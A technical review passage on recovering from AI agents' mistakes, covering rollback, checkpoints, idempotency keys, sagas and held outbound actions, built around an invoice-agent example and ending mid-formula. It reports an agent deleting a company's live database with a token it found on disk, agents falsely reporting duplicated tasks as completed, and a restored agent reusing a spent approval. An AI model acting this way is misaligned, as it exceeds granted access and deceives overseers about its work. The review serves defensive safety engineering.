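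A model could instead judge each button as the agent reaches it. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 4,939 actions from 193 websites, which human annotators had rated safe, low-risk or high-risk. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised between 24% and 59% of the high-risk actions, depending on the type of website and how the page was presented to them. Newer models probably do better. A small model that the researchers trained for the task recognised 90% of high-risk actions on new websites of the kinds it was trained on, but 67% on social and entertainment sites, which were absent from its training.

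Models also relied too much on wording. They rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although pressing it did not necessarily place an order. The new Save button could lead to the opposite mistake, because it sounds harmless but isn't. Even people cannot always judge a button by its appearance, and Zheng and colleagues let their annotators change a rating after seeing what the action did. *Computer Control by Agentic Systems with World Models of User Interfaces* (Hartmann and Carbune, 2025) proposes that agents learn reversibility from such outcomes, with a larger penalty for irreversible mistakes, but reports no results.

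### Tightening permissions on unfamiliar pages

If an action's class may be out of date, the agent should have less freedom until someone has confirmed the class. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that when a company gives an agent permissions because it did well in tests, those tests justify the permissions only while the test conditions hold, even if the agent stays the same. For example, a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets might have to ask before each trade during a crash and regain its freedom later.

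Earlier approvals should also lapse when conditions change. In Shajari's example, an agent's trading limit falls while its order is waiting in a queue, and the program rejects the order even though it was within the limit when the agent placed it. Similarly, if a person approves twenty drafts and the portal changes before the agent submits them, that approval should expire. Shajari has tested the design only in a simulated trading system, so its value for other work has been argued but not shown.

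For the invoice agent, permissions could depend on both reversibility and familiarity:

| Action | Familiar page and document | Unfamiliar document | Unfamiliar page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Save a draft | Go ahead | Go ahead | Hold until someone has tested the button |
| Submit | Approve in batches | Approve one by one | Hold until someone has tested the button |
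| Pay or email a supplier | Approve one by one | Approve one by one | Hold until someone has tested the button |

The German invoice would become a draft as usual, and a person would see the amount of 1.25 euros before the agent submitted it.

Tighter permissions mean more interruptions, most of them unnecessary. If about one invoice in nine with an unfamiliar template contains a mistake, as Gómez and Sánchez's figures suggested, eight of nine pauses will delay correct work. That delay is probably acceptable before the agent clicks Submit, but not before it saves a draft it can delete. Developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) similarly said their restrictions made agents less flexible or required more human oversight. People who approve too many harmless actions may also stop reading the requests.

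The operator can adjust the gate as evidence comes in. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to execute an action, ask about it or refuse it. Changing a single threshold makes the model stricter or more lenient without retraining. The invoice program could record how often a person corrects an invoice the gate holds. If someone has carefully checked 80 invoices in a supplier's new template and corrected none, the operator can reasonably treat that template as familiar.

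## Returning an agent to an earlier point in its run

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't stop it from opening the wrong menu or filling in the wrong tab. After such a mistake, the agent can try to fix it from where it is, restart the task, or return to a point before the mistake and continue from there. This last option, called rollback, requires deciding what to save during the run, when to go back, how far to go back, and what to remember afterwards.

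Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, write a rollback from step $t$ to an earlier step $r$ as

$$(s_t, h_t, M) \rightarrow (s_r, h_r, M^+).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the environment, such as files or web pages, and $h$ is the agent's history. A checkpoint contains both. $M$ is the notes that the program keeps outside the checkpoints, and $M^+$ is those notes plus what the agent learned from the abandoned steps. Many systems restore or keep only some of these three parts.

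### Resetting the browser to an earlier address

The simplest method for a website restores the page and the history. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *WebRollback*, use one language model in three roles:

1. The model chooses an action, and the program carries it out in the browser.
2. The model critiques the resulting page and decides whether to continue or go back.
3. If it decides to go back, the model receives a list of all earlier steps and picks one.
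4. The program loads the web address it recorded at that step and deletes the later steps from the history.

This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches 16 steps. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary agent, which could only go back one page at a time, and with a best-first agent, which scores each page and jumps to the most promising one. All three worked on live websites, and GPT-4o judged whether they succeeded. The table gives the average and spread over three runs.

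| Model and benchmark | Ordinary agent | Best-first | WebRollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% ± 1.7 | 39.8% ± 3.2 | 44.3% ± 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% ± 3.6 | 21.2% ± 0.4 | 24.1% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% ± 1.6 | 48.0% ± 2.3 | 51.9% ± 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% ± 0.7 | 23.8% ± 1.2 | 27.4% ± 0.9 |

Llama gained six points on WebVoyager, which is large compared with the spread between runs. Qwen gained just over two points, less than the spread of its own rollback runs, so its gain may be chance. Both models date from 2024, and a current model may get out of dead ends more often without help.

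The gain seems to come from wasting fewer steps. The ordinary agent got into trouble and had to work its way back in 19% of runs, compared with 7% for the agent with explicit rollback. The best-first agent jumped between pages more often than WebRollback did, partly because a page on the right path can look unpromising until the agent reaches the end of that path.

Loading an address brings back a page but not necessarily the agent's work on it. Text the agent typed may be gone, and the two tabs of the redesigned invoice form may share one address, so loading it could open the wrong tab. Loading an earlier page also doesn't undo a form submission. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that payments and emails need separate handling.

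Desktop programs have no URLs to return to, so going back is itself a task that the agent can fail. In *BEAP-Agent* (2026), a desktop agent backtracked in 35.8% of tasks. Its attempts to backtrack took 2.72 steps on average, and 65.5% of them reached a valid state.

Comparing the page before and after each action can help an agent decide when to go back. *BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed rule with a trained model. The rule rejects actions that are invalid or leave the page unchanged, and the model assesses whether the new page brings the task closer to completion. If an action fails either check, another model proposes a different one. On Mobile3M, a benchmark of phone tasks, the agent succeeded 54.1% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the best earlier system. But Mobile3M consists of recorded pages, so no action has effects that remain after the agent goes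 back. The fixed rule would also accept a click on the new Save button, because the click changes the page.

### Restoring files and history together

Some systems return to an earlier state by resetting the environment and repeating the actions that led to that state. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, GA-Rollback. A separate assistant reviews each action and can call for a rollback, which the program carries out only if the words in the assistant's advice have an average probability of at least 0.93. With Qwen2.5-14B, success in a simulated shop rose from 34.0% to 41.2%. Repeating actions is harmless in a simulation, but on the invoice portal it could submit an earlier invoice a second time.

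AgentRewind avoids this by restoring the kept steps from a log without carrying them out again. It saves the agent's context and the changes to its working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it asks for a list of checkpoints, each with a summary of what happened next. It picks one and writes a note about what it has learned. The program then restores the files and the context, adds the notes from all abandoned attempts, and lets the agent continue.

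The researchers tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only about the first requirement it had not met. A run ended in failure if the agent missed the same requirement five times in a row. The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time to see what each contributed. The results are for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Version | Assignments completed |
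|---|---|
| No going back | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No notes kept | 51.2% |

Returning an agent to an earlier point without restoring its files, or without keeping notes, was worse than never returning it. If the files aren't restored, they still contain later changes that are missing from the agent's history.

One assignment shows why it matters how far back an agent goes. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. In every version of the run, either a wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite the damaged files with valid ones, or the agent failed another requirement. The agent that carried on could not recreate the original files exactly and met nine of the ten requirements.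 The agent that started again recovered the files each time but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs, noted the harmful setting and met all ten.

The gain of more than 25 points probably overstates what most operators could expect. The researchers built this benchmark themselves from long assignments in which many routine operations are hard to undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%. In a test that started from 50 failed runs, it rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that carried on without rewinding. The agents also received a reliable report after every submission, whereas an invoice agent that fails silently gets none unless the operator's checks provide it.

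A running program also holds information in memory, and if only the files are restored, it may continue to use contents that are no longer on the disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) restores both together and saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds of work, which the system does while it waits for the model's next answer, and going back takes about 2 milliseconds. Two other systems tested in the paper took 425 and 644 milliseconds to go back. At DeltaBox's speed, a program can save a checkpoint before every action, but only if it controls the machine. It couldn't do this for the invoice portal, which runs on someone else's machine.

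### Choosing the moment, the distance and the notes

An agent may not notice that it is stuck, or may give up on a good approach too soon. In the system that Yu and colleagues call Rollback-Induced Reflection, the agent can therefore request a rollback, but a reviewer decides. The reviewer is the same language model with different instructions. It also inspects the run on a schedule, and after each inspection it sets the number of steps until the next one:

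$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min}).$$

The urgency $\rho$ runs from 0 to 1, and the standard limits on the gap between reviews are 4 and 8 steps. At an urgency of 0.75, the next review comes after 5 steps. For an invoice agent, that review could easily come one step after it clicks Submit, so its operator should add a fixed review before that click.

To decide how far to go back, the model first narrows the search to a range of steps that probably contains the cause. It then looks for the latest checkpoint in that range without the obstacle, because this preserves the most useful work. If the invoice agent selects the wrong supplier at step 3 and notices at step 9, it should return to just before step 3. Returning to step 6 would keep the wrong supplier, and returning to step 1 would discard correct work.

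The notes cover the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. They leave out claims about the agent's current situation, such as its location or what it is holding, because the rollback may have made these false. The model must also attach a condition to each cause of failure, because a bare note that something "does not work" would discourage the agent from trying it in any circumstances.

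Yu and colleagues tested the system on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and research questions (GAIA). With Qwen3.8-27B, its average success rate was 76.5%, compared with 71.9% for an ordinary agent and 73.5% for Reflexion, an older method that restarts a failed task with a written lesson. Reflexion did slightly better on the research questions. With the older DeepSeek-V3, the system raised the average from 62.9% to 69.4%, while GA-Rollback lowered it to 47.7%. GA-Rollback also went back about three times as often as the system did in the science experiments, so frequent rollbacks don't show that a system is recovering well.

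For the science experiments, the researchers separated the effect of the notes from that of going back:

| Version, with Qwen3.8-27B | Experiments completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 70.1% |
| Notes without going back | 75.6% |
| Going back without passing notes to the agent | 74.2% |
| Both | 79.7% |

In a simulated laboratory, restoring an earlier state and having a reviewer write notes during the run each helped without the other. An operator who cannot restore a website might therefore still benefit from a reviewer's notes, although an invoice portal is very different from a simulated laboratory.

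Wrong notes can undo the benefit of a correct rollback. In one household task, the agent had to clean a cloth and put it on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first, and since it could hold only one object, every attempt to take something else returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer blamed the objects, and the notes came to describe the cloth as impossible to pick up. The fourth rollback returned the agent to a point where its hand was empty, but the agent picked up the towel again and carried on as before. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

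In another failed run, the agent needed to make red paper and had a recipe that told it to mix paper with red paint. It read the recipe 13 times and tried 39 ways of looking at or picking up the paper, but never tried to mix anything. Most of the notes repeated in different words that it needed the right name or method. It generally returned to reasonable points, but nothing in the notes gave it a reason to act differently.

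### What happens on the redesigned portal

An agent that goes back can try the same page again. Suppose the invoice agent opens the redesigned form at step 1, fills in the two tabs at steps 2 and 3, and presses Save at step 4. The program then finds a newly submitted invoice instead of a new draft, so it returns the agent to the point before step 4.

If the program restores the filled-in form and the history exactly, the model receives the same input as the first time and chooses Save with the same probability, $\pi_\theta(\text{Save} \mid h_4)$. A 95% chance stays 95%, because the rollback has deleted the only evidence against pressing the button. The model will probably save a second copy of the invoice. The notes have to supply what the model would have learned from the deleted steps, so that it chooses according to $\pi_\theta(a \mid h_4, M^+)$ instead.

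If the program can only reload the form's address, the form may come back empty while the history says that both tabs are complete. It should then return to the point before step 2, so that history and page agree. It also has to sort what the agent might remember:

| Possible note | What to do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both tabs are complete | Discard | The reloaded form is empty |
| On the form with two tabs, Save also submits | Keep | The button still does this |
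| This invoice has been submitted | Keep, after checking the portal's list | Going back did not withdraw it |
| Save does not work | Correct | The agent might press Submit instead |

A method designed for simulations could easily get the note about the submitted invoice wrong. Yu and colleagues instruct their model to treat past achievements as history, because rollback reverses them in their simulations. On the portal, however, the invoice stays submitted after a rollback. Whether a note is out of date depends on what the program has restored, which the program can track more reliably than the model can. The program should therefore record every attempt to submit in a log whose entries no rollback can remove, and check that log before the agent acts on the invoice again.

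With these notes, the agent leaves the first invoice alone until someone has dealt with the submission. For the next invoice, it can check the form before it presses Save. But if company policy requires a stored draft, the agent can't reach one from any earlier step, and further rollbacks would only waste time and risk more submissions. GA-Rollback allows six rollbacks per task, and Yu and colleagues allow twenty. An invoice agent should probably stop after a second failure at the same button.

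The German invoice is a milder case of the same problem. If the agent goes back and reads 1.250,00 with the same software, it will get 1.25 again. A note such as "this supplier uses a comma for decimals" changes how the agent reads the page, while "the amount was wrong" is little help.

### Later work that depends on the discarded step

A program may be able to restore a step even when other work already relies on its result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads three people's calendars, proposes meeting times and sends invitations for one of them. The calendar data then turns out to be out of date. The program can return to the first step and produce a new list of times, but the invitations already sent may be for a time that is not on the new list.

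DART allows a local rollback only if no completed later step has used the result being undone and the rollback doesn't cross an effect that the operator has marked as off limits. Otherwise it runs the whole task again. In one test with a scheduling form, DART recovered the task, but the checkpoints in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, failed to do so because later work was already complete. An audit of 47 recovery attempts found no mistakes among the 35 that DART allowed or the 12 it blocked.

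People have to define the steps, their results and their permitted effects in advance, and DART reacts only to errors that the program can observe. For the invoice agent, rerunning the whole task could also create duplicates.

### What current products save

Several programming agents now offer checkpoints to ordinary users, and their makers document the checkpoints' limitations. Anthropic's Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each instruction from the user. Claude Code's *File checkpointing* describes a version for developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's toolkit. Amazon's Kiro (*Checkpoints and rewind*), Google's Gemini CLI (*Checkpointing*) and the app-building service Replit (*Checkpoints and Rollbacks*) have similar features.

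| Product | Files and data | Conversation | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools | The user chooses whether to restore it | Omits changes made by shell commands and most edits by helper agents |
| Claude Code, developer toolkit | Files changed with its editing tools | Stays as it is | Omits most changes made by shell commands and most edits by helper agents |
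| Kiro | Files changed with its built-in tools | Returns with the files | Omits changes made by shell commands and external tools |
| Gemini CLI | Project files | Returns with the files | Off unless the user enables it |
| Replit | Project files and connected databases | Saved in the checkpoint | Does not restore the production database automatically |

Users can easily overlook the omission of shell commands. If an agent edits one file with its editing tool and deletes another with a typed command, a rollback may restore only the first, leaving a mix of old and new files that never existed together before. Like the undo commands tested on files, going back in Kiro also discards any edits the user made by hand after the agent changed a file.

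The products handle the conversation much as the incomplete versions of AgentRewind do. Anthropic's toolkit restores the files but not the conversation, which still records the changes that were undone. Kiro removes the later conversation, including anything the agent learned from its mistake. In either case, the developer or user should tell the agent what happened. Claude Code makes this fairly easy because, after restoring the conversation, it puts the user's original instruction back in the input field, where the user can add a warning before resending it.

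Gemini CLI also saves the action the agent was about to take and proposes it again after a restore. The user can run it, change it or ignore it. This is convenient if the action was sound and something else went wrong, but if the action itself was the mistake, a user who approves it without thinking will repeat it.

Replit's pages disagree about whether a checkpoint rollback always restores the development database, the copy that programmers use for testing. *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes restoring it as an option the user must select, while *Data recovery* describes it as part of every rollback. It is therefore safer to try a rollback with unimportant data before relying on it. The production database, which holds the live app's data, needs a separate restore, so a user who rolls back only the code may end up with old code that is incompatible with the current data.

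## Repairing effects that a checkpoint cannot restore

A company can restore its own files and databases, but it has no checkpoint for the invoice portal, a supplier's inbox or the bank. If the agent has changed something there, the operator has to find out what happened and then take new actions to offset it. After a timeout, finding out what happened can be harder than offsetting it.

### Why checking before a retry is not enough

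After a timeout on Submit, the request may be lost, completed or still in progress. Guessing wrong is more expensive when the request is a payment. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 36 workflows and 36 faults, includes a charge that goes through before the agent sees a connection timeout. An agent that mistakes the timeout for a failure and retries charges the customer twice.

Before retrying a request, an agent can check whether the first attempt took effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* measured how well this works. Nine models did jobs such as billing customers on simulated services, while a test program injected faults and recorded every action that took effect. When a service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in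 56% of runs, because they checked, saw no sign of the action and resent the request before the original went through. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

More careful checking cannot solve this. Suppose a request times out at $t_0$ and new invoices appear in the portal's list after a delay $\lambda$. If the request was lost, an agent that always finishes the job within time $T$ has to resend it by $t_0+T$. Suppose instead that the request was only slow and takes effect at $t_0+\delta$, where $\delta > T+\lambda$. The agent sees exactly the same things before resending in both cases, so it resends here too, and the company ends up with two invoices. To avoid duplicates, the agent must sometimes leave a lost request unfinished, unless the service gives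 it more help.

The portal's owner can help by guaranteeing that every request succeeds or fails within a deadline $\Delta$. The agent can then wait until $t_0+\Delta+\lambda$ and trust the list. With a two-minute deadline and a list that lags by three minutes, the agent waits five minutes. In tests where slow requests took 90 seconds, assuming a two-minute deadline raised the share of runs without a missing or duplicate action from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the share was only 84% even with a one-hour wait, and the average run took 50 minutes.

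A request identifier, or idempotency key, works without waiting. The agent's program sends the same unique code with every attempt at an action. The service acts on the first request with that code and answers any later one with the original result, so resending is safe in all three cases. When every simulated service accepted identifiers, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent sent its first attempt without an identifier or made up a new one for the retry. The program, rather than the model, should therefore create and keep the identifier.

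The invoice agent fills in a web form, which probably has no field for such a code. The supplier's invoice number can be used instead if the portal rejects a second invoice with the same supplier and number. The operator should test this with the fictitious supplier, because some portals may only show a warning and still accept the duplicate.

Some services also offer a status query, which returns the outcome of a particular request. "Completed" or "rejected" is conclusive, but "not found" may only mean that the request is not visible yet. Delayed evidence can even do harm. In the tests, the strongest models duplicated fewer actions on services with no list to check (13%) than on services with one (28% to 31%), because without a list they usually asked a person.

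The operator also needs to check the software between the model and the service. Many client libraries retry failed requests automatically. When the researcher simulated these retries, the share of runs without a missing or duplicate action fell from 72% to 50%, because the library had often sent the duplicate request before the model received any error.

### Choosing the next step from incomplete evidence

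Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, describe a program that keeps track of everything that might have happened. It starts with a set $B_0$ of possible states of the services. After each action $a_t$ and response $o_{t+1}$, it keeps only the states that would have produced that response:

$$B_{t+1} = \{\, f(s,a_t) : s \in B_t,\ \mathrm{obs}(s,a_t)=o_{t+1} \,\}.$$

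Here $f(s,a_t)$ is the state that action $a_t$ produces from $s$. The program can query a service, write to it, wait, compensate or hand the task to a person. It rejects any action that could cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in even one remaining state, however unlikely. A planner then looks up to six steps ahead and picks the permitted action most likely to lead to provable completion. The task counts as complete only if it is complete in every remaining state and will stay complete when pending requests take effect.

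After the timeout on Submit, the invoice may be lost, stored or still in progress. If it is still missing from the list after the usual lag, the program can rule out that it was stored. The submission could still be in progress, so the program must not resend the invoice without a valid identifier. It can enter other invoices while it waits for the portal's deadline, or call a person if there is no deadline.

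The researchers tested the planner on 37 hidden outcomes in 20 invented business scenarios. It completed 28 safely and provably, but so did three simpler methods that used the same safety check. Compared with one of them, the planner reduced simulated fees from 192 units to 188 but increased total computing time from 0.14 seconds to 9.5 seconds. Fixed rules are probably enough for an operator, provided they include the check. In one unresolved case the action had succeeded, but no query could confirm it, so the program was right not to report success.

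In a second test, two small open models chose the actions and the same check blocked unsafe ones. The models completed 9 of 58 runs when they saw only the evidence, and 30 of 58 when they also saw the planner's suggestion. Suggestions from the simpler rules might have helped just as much, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that. They also gave the program a complete list of possible delays and results for every future attempt. No customer has such a list for someone else's portal, and the check could allow a duplicate if the list left out a possibility.

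### Compensating in reverse order

Once the operator knows that a wrong action took effect, the next job is to offset it. For work with several steps, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating step $C_i$. If the work fails after step $k$, the program runs the compensations backwards, so the full sequence is

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

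Suppose the company lets its agent approve invoices and email suppliers. The agent enters the German invoice as 1.25 euros, approves it, and tells the supplier that 1.25 euros is on its way. The payment program then compares the amount with the purchase order and refuses to pay. The saga runs as follows:

| Order | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email the supplier a correction | The supplier has read both messages |
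| 2 | Revoke the approval | Both decisions stay in the audit log |
| 3 | Withdraw the invoice | The portal may treat the invoice number as used |

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent tried to withdraw the invoice first, the portal might reject the withdrawal because someone had approved the invoice. The used invoice number is still a problem, since the rule against duplicates would now block the corrected invoice.

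Compensations can also fail. The agent may have permission to approve invoices but not to revoke an approval, or the revocation may time out, leaving it unclear whether it took effect. If the approval timed out, the revocation could reach the portal first and do nothing, and the approval would then take effect. The program should therefore establish what happened to an action before compensating for it.

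Reordering the steps would have avoided the worst of this. If the agent had sent its email only after the purchase-order check, the failed saga would have left no effects outside the company and its portal.

### Planning compensations or reading them from a log

SagaLLM applies sagas to agents by planning the whole task in advance. A language model writes the plan, a person checks it, and a model turns it into a program that includes a compensation for each action. If something fails, the program runs the compensations in reverse order and may plan again.

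*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose one action at a time and logs every tool call. After an error, RAC retries if the problem seems temporary and then looks for another tool. If neither works, it compensates for the logged calls in reverse order and adds a summary to the agent's context. The developer or the tool's description specifies which tool reverses which, and RAC uses a language model to identify the right tool if neither does.

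RAC and SagaLLM did about equally well on simulated customer service with Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeding in 97% to 100% of tasks, compared with 45% to 90% for an ordinary agent. They differed more when the task did not mention a possible failure. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the right response was to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. With the more capable GPT-5.4, no system did it in three runs.

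These numbers are too small to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to rebuild parts of SagaLLM because its published code failed. But SagaLLM's replanning seems risky. In an extra run without spending limits, SagaLLM used five million tokens on a scheduling problem that had no solution and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

RAC has two rules that the invoice agent's operator should change. It treats a tool without a known compensation as having no side effects, so it might proceed as if nobody had received the email. Its published procedure also retries apparently temporary errors without first checking whether the action took effect, which is unsafe after a timeout on Submit.

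STRATUS deals with agents that operate cloud services. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes STRATUS's "transactional no-regression" property as a rollback mechanism. Roughly, a repair must not leave the service worse than before, so STRATUS has to be able to undo one that does. This suits a company that controls the servers, which the portal's customer does not. According to the survey, the evidence for such safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

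### Holding outside actions until the work has passed its checks

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions according to whether the program can reverse or delay them. A hotel booking goes through immediately, and the program cancels it if the trip is called off. A confirmation email waits in a queue, because an email that has not left the company needs no correction. The agent receives a message that the email is queued, and the program sends it only when the whole group of actions is ready and no earlier work on the same records is outstanding.

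The researchers tested this with runs in which something went wrong, so no email should have been sent. An ordinary saga sent 400 of the 500 emails, and a system that restored checkpoints and repeated the work sent 200. Atomix sent none, and it still delivered all 500 emails in runs that went well. Two other designs with a similar gate did equally well. When the researchers deliberately gave the email the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500.

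Atomix also helps with faults, though not clearly more than checkpoints do. With faults in 30% of tool calls, it completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks without leftover effects, compared with 16 for the system that restored checkpoints. Most of the other designs, including sagas, completed almost none without leftover effects.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and holds outside actions until it has checked the agent's entire task. It makes file changes in a separate copy and puts messages and other outside requests in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce others. At the end, it checks the changes, requests and records together, then either applies the changes and releases the requests or discards both.

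The final check can catch problems that no single step reveals. For example, an agent might read a log containing a secret key, summarise it and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may pass on the secret. For the invoice agent, the check could compare the amount in the email with the purchase order, even if the agent wrote the email many steps after it misread the PDF.

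Cordon stopped all 45 risky runs in its main test before they did harm. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed the rest. But the researchers designed these runs around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it may do worse on mistakes that nobody anticipated. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Holding actions for approval slows the agent down. When a person or program approved every held action, the average run took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, an increase of 22.7%. Rejecting risky actions made runs slightly shorter than normal, because the agent stopped early. Real delays could be far longer, since an approver who has gone home may not look at the outbox until morning, and an early-payment discount could expire in the meantime.

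| System | When the email about 1.25 euros leaves | If the purchase-order check fails |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | When the plan reaches it | Sends a correction if the plan includes one |
| RAC | When the agent sends it | Sends a correction if it knows of one |
| Atomix | When its group of actions is ready | Discards the email |
| Cordon | After a check of the whole task | Discards the email |

Holding an action does not work if the agent needs its result to continue, such as a confirmation number from the portal. The program also cannot release several held actions as one, so if it sends the email and the payment then fails, the supplier has still received the email. Both Atomix and Cordon need a correct description of each action, so a change like the new Save button can make them fail too.

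### When a restored agent pays again

Restoring a checkpoint can undo the protection that request identifiers provide. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent generates a reference number and transfers $500 to Bob. The next tool crashes the agent, and the software restores it to a point before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it transfers the money again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate payment, and Bob receives $1,000.

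The researchers reproduced this with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. A conventional program would normally repeat its request exactly, but a language model writes the request again and may change it, even at the setting that makes its output most repeatable. Bob could also get another payment each time he crashed the agent on purpose.

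A used approval can become usable again in the same way. If a manager gives an agent permission to delete one customer's data, someone could let the agent use it, restore the agent to a point before the deletion, and direct it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts at this worked when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

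Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint and using a small model to compare each new request with the log. If the restored invoice agent submitted the same invoice under a new reference, the program would return the portal's original confirmation without sending the invoice again. If the agent had corrected the amount from 1.25 to 1,250 euros, the program would block the request, show the earlier submission and require the agent to declare a new line of work. This pause is useful because the invoice for 1.25 euros is still in the portal.

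The researchers have not tested this remedy, and the comparing model could make mistakes. For invoices, an operator can more simply have the program build the identifier from the supplier and invoice number, so a restored agent cannot produce a different one. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) follows up by testing how five agent frameworks resume from checkpoints, and offers a fix to the code that saves and loads checkpoints.

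### What people want from a recovery

There are often several ways to recover from a mistake. An agent that has entered the wrong invoice could withdraw it, warn the accounts department, or review every invoice it has entered this year. Researchers collected 1,130 judgments from people, each comparing two recovery plans. People tended to prefer practical, targeted plans to comprehensive long-term ones, although their priorities depended on the situation.

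The researchers trained a model on these judgments to choose among several plans that an agent wrote. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 computer-use tasks in which the harm has already happened and the agent must return to a safe state. Human judges rated the resulting recoveries above those of an ordinary agent and of an agent that chose its plans using written criteria.

A preferred plan may not be enough, however. Withdrawing one invoice is targeted and quick, but if the agent misread 1.250,00 on that invoice, it has probably misread other amounts from German suppliers. Someone should at least check those amounts before closing the matter.

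### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they were deleted too. PocketOS's newest other backup was three months old.

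According to Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and sent the delete command directly to Railway's programming interface, which carried it out at once. If the agent had used Railway's dashboard, an operator would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Whether the deletion could be undone therefore depended on how the agent performed it, and a register that listed only "delete volume" would have been wrong for one of the two routes.

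Railway recovered the PocketOS data, although the deletion had looked permanent. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about a different volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee told the customer that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and final. Crane announced the PocketOS recovery on 27 April, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported, and Abdelwahab confirms that the customer got all the data back. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reports, attributes the recovery to off-site disaster backups. Before the recovery, PocketOS staff had been reconstructing bookings from payment receipts and email logs.

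Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours as well, which would have given PocketOS time to reverse the mistake itself. A customer still cannot count on its provider having another copy, so it should keep a recent backup in a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can access, and practise restoring from it.

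## Deciding when the agent should stop and ask

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data could have asked someone first, which would have taken a few minutes. But an agent that asks before every action doesn't save people any work. Whether an agent should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and what a person's time costs.

### The cost of asking and the cost of a mistake

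DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this into a rule. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent is right, $c_\ell$ the cost of a person's review and $c_w$ the cost of a mistake. Asking costs $c_\ell$. Going ahead costs nothing if the agent is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong, so its average cost is $(1-p)\,c_w$. Asking is cheaper if $c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w$, which is the same as

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

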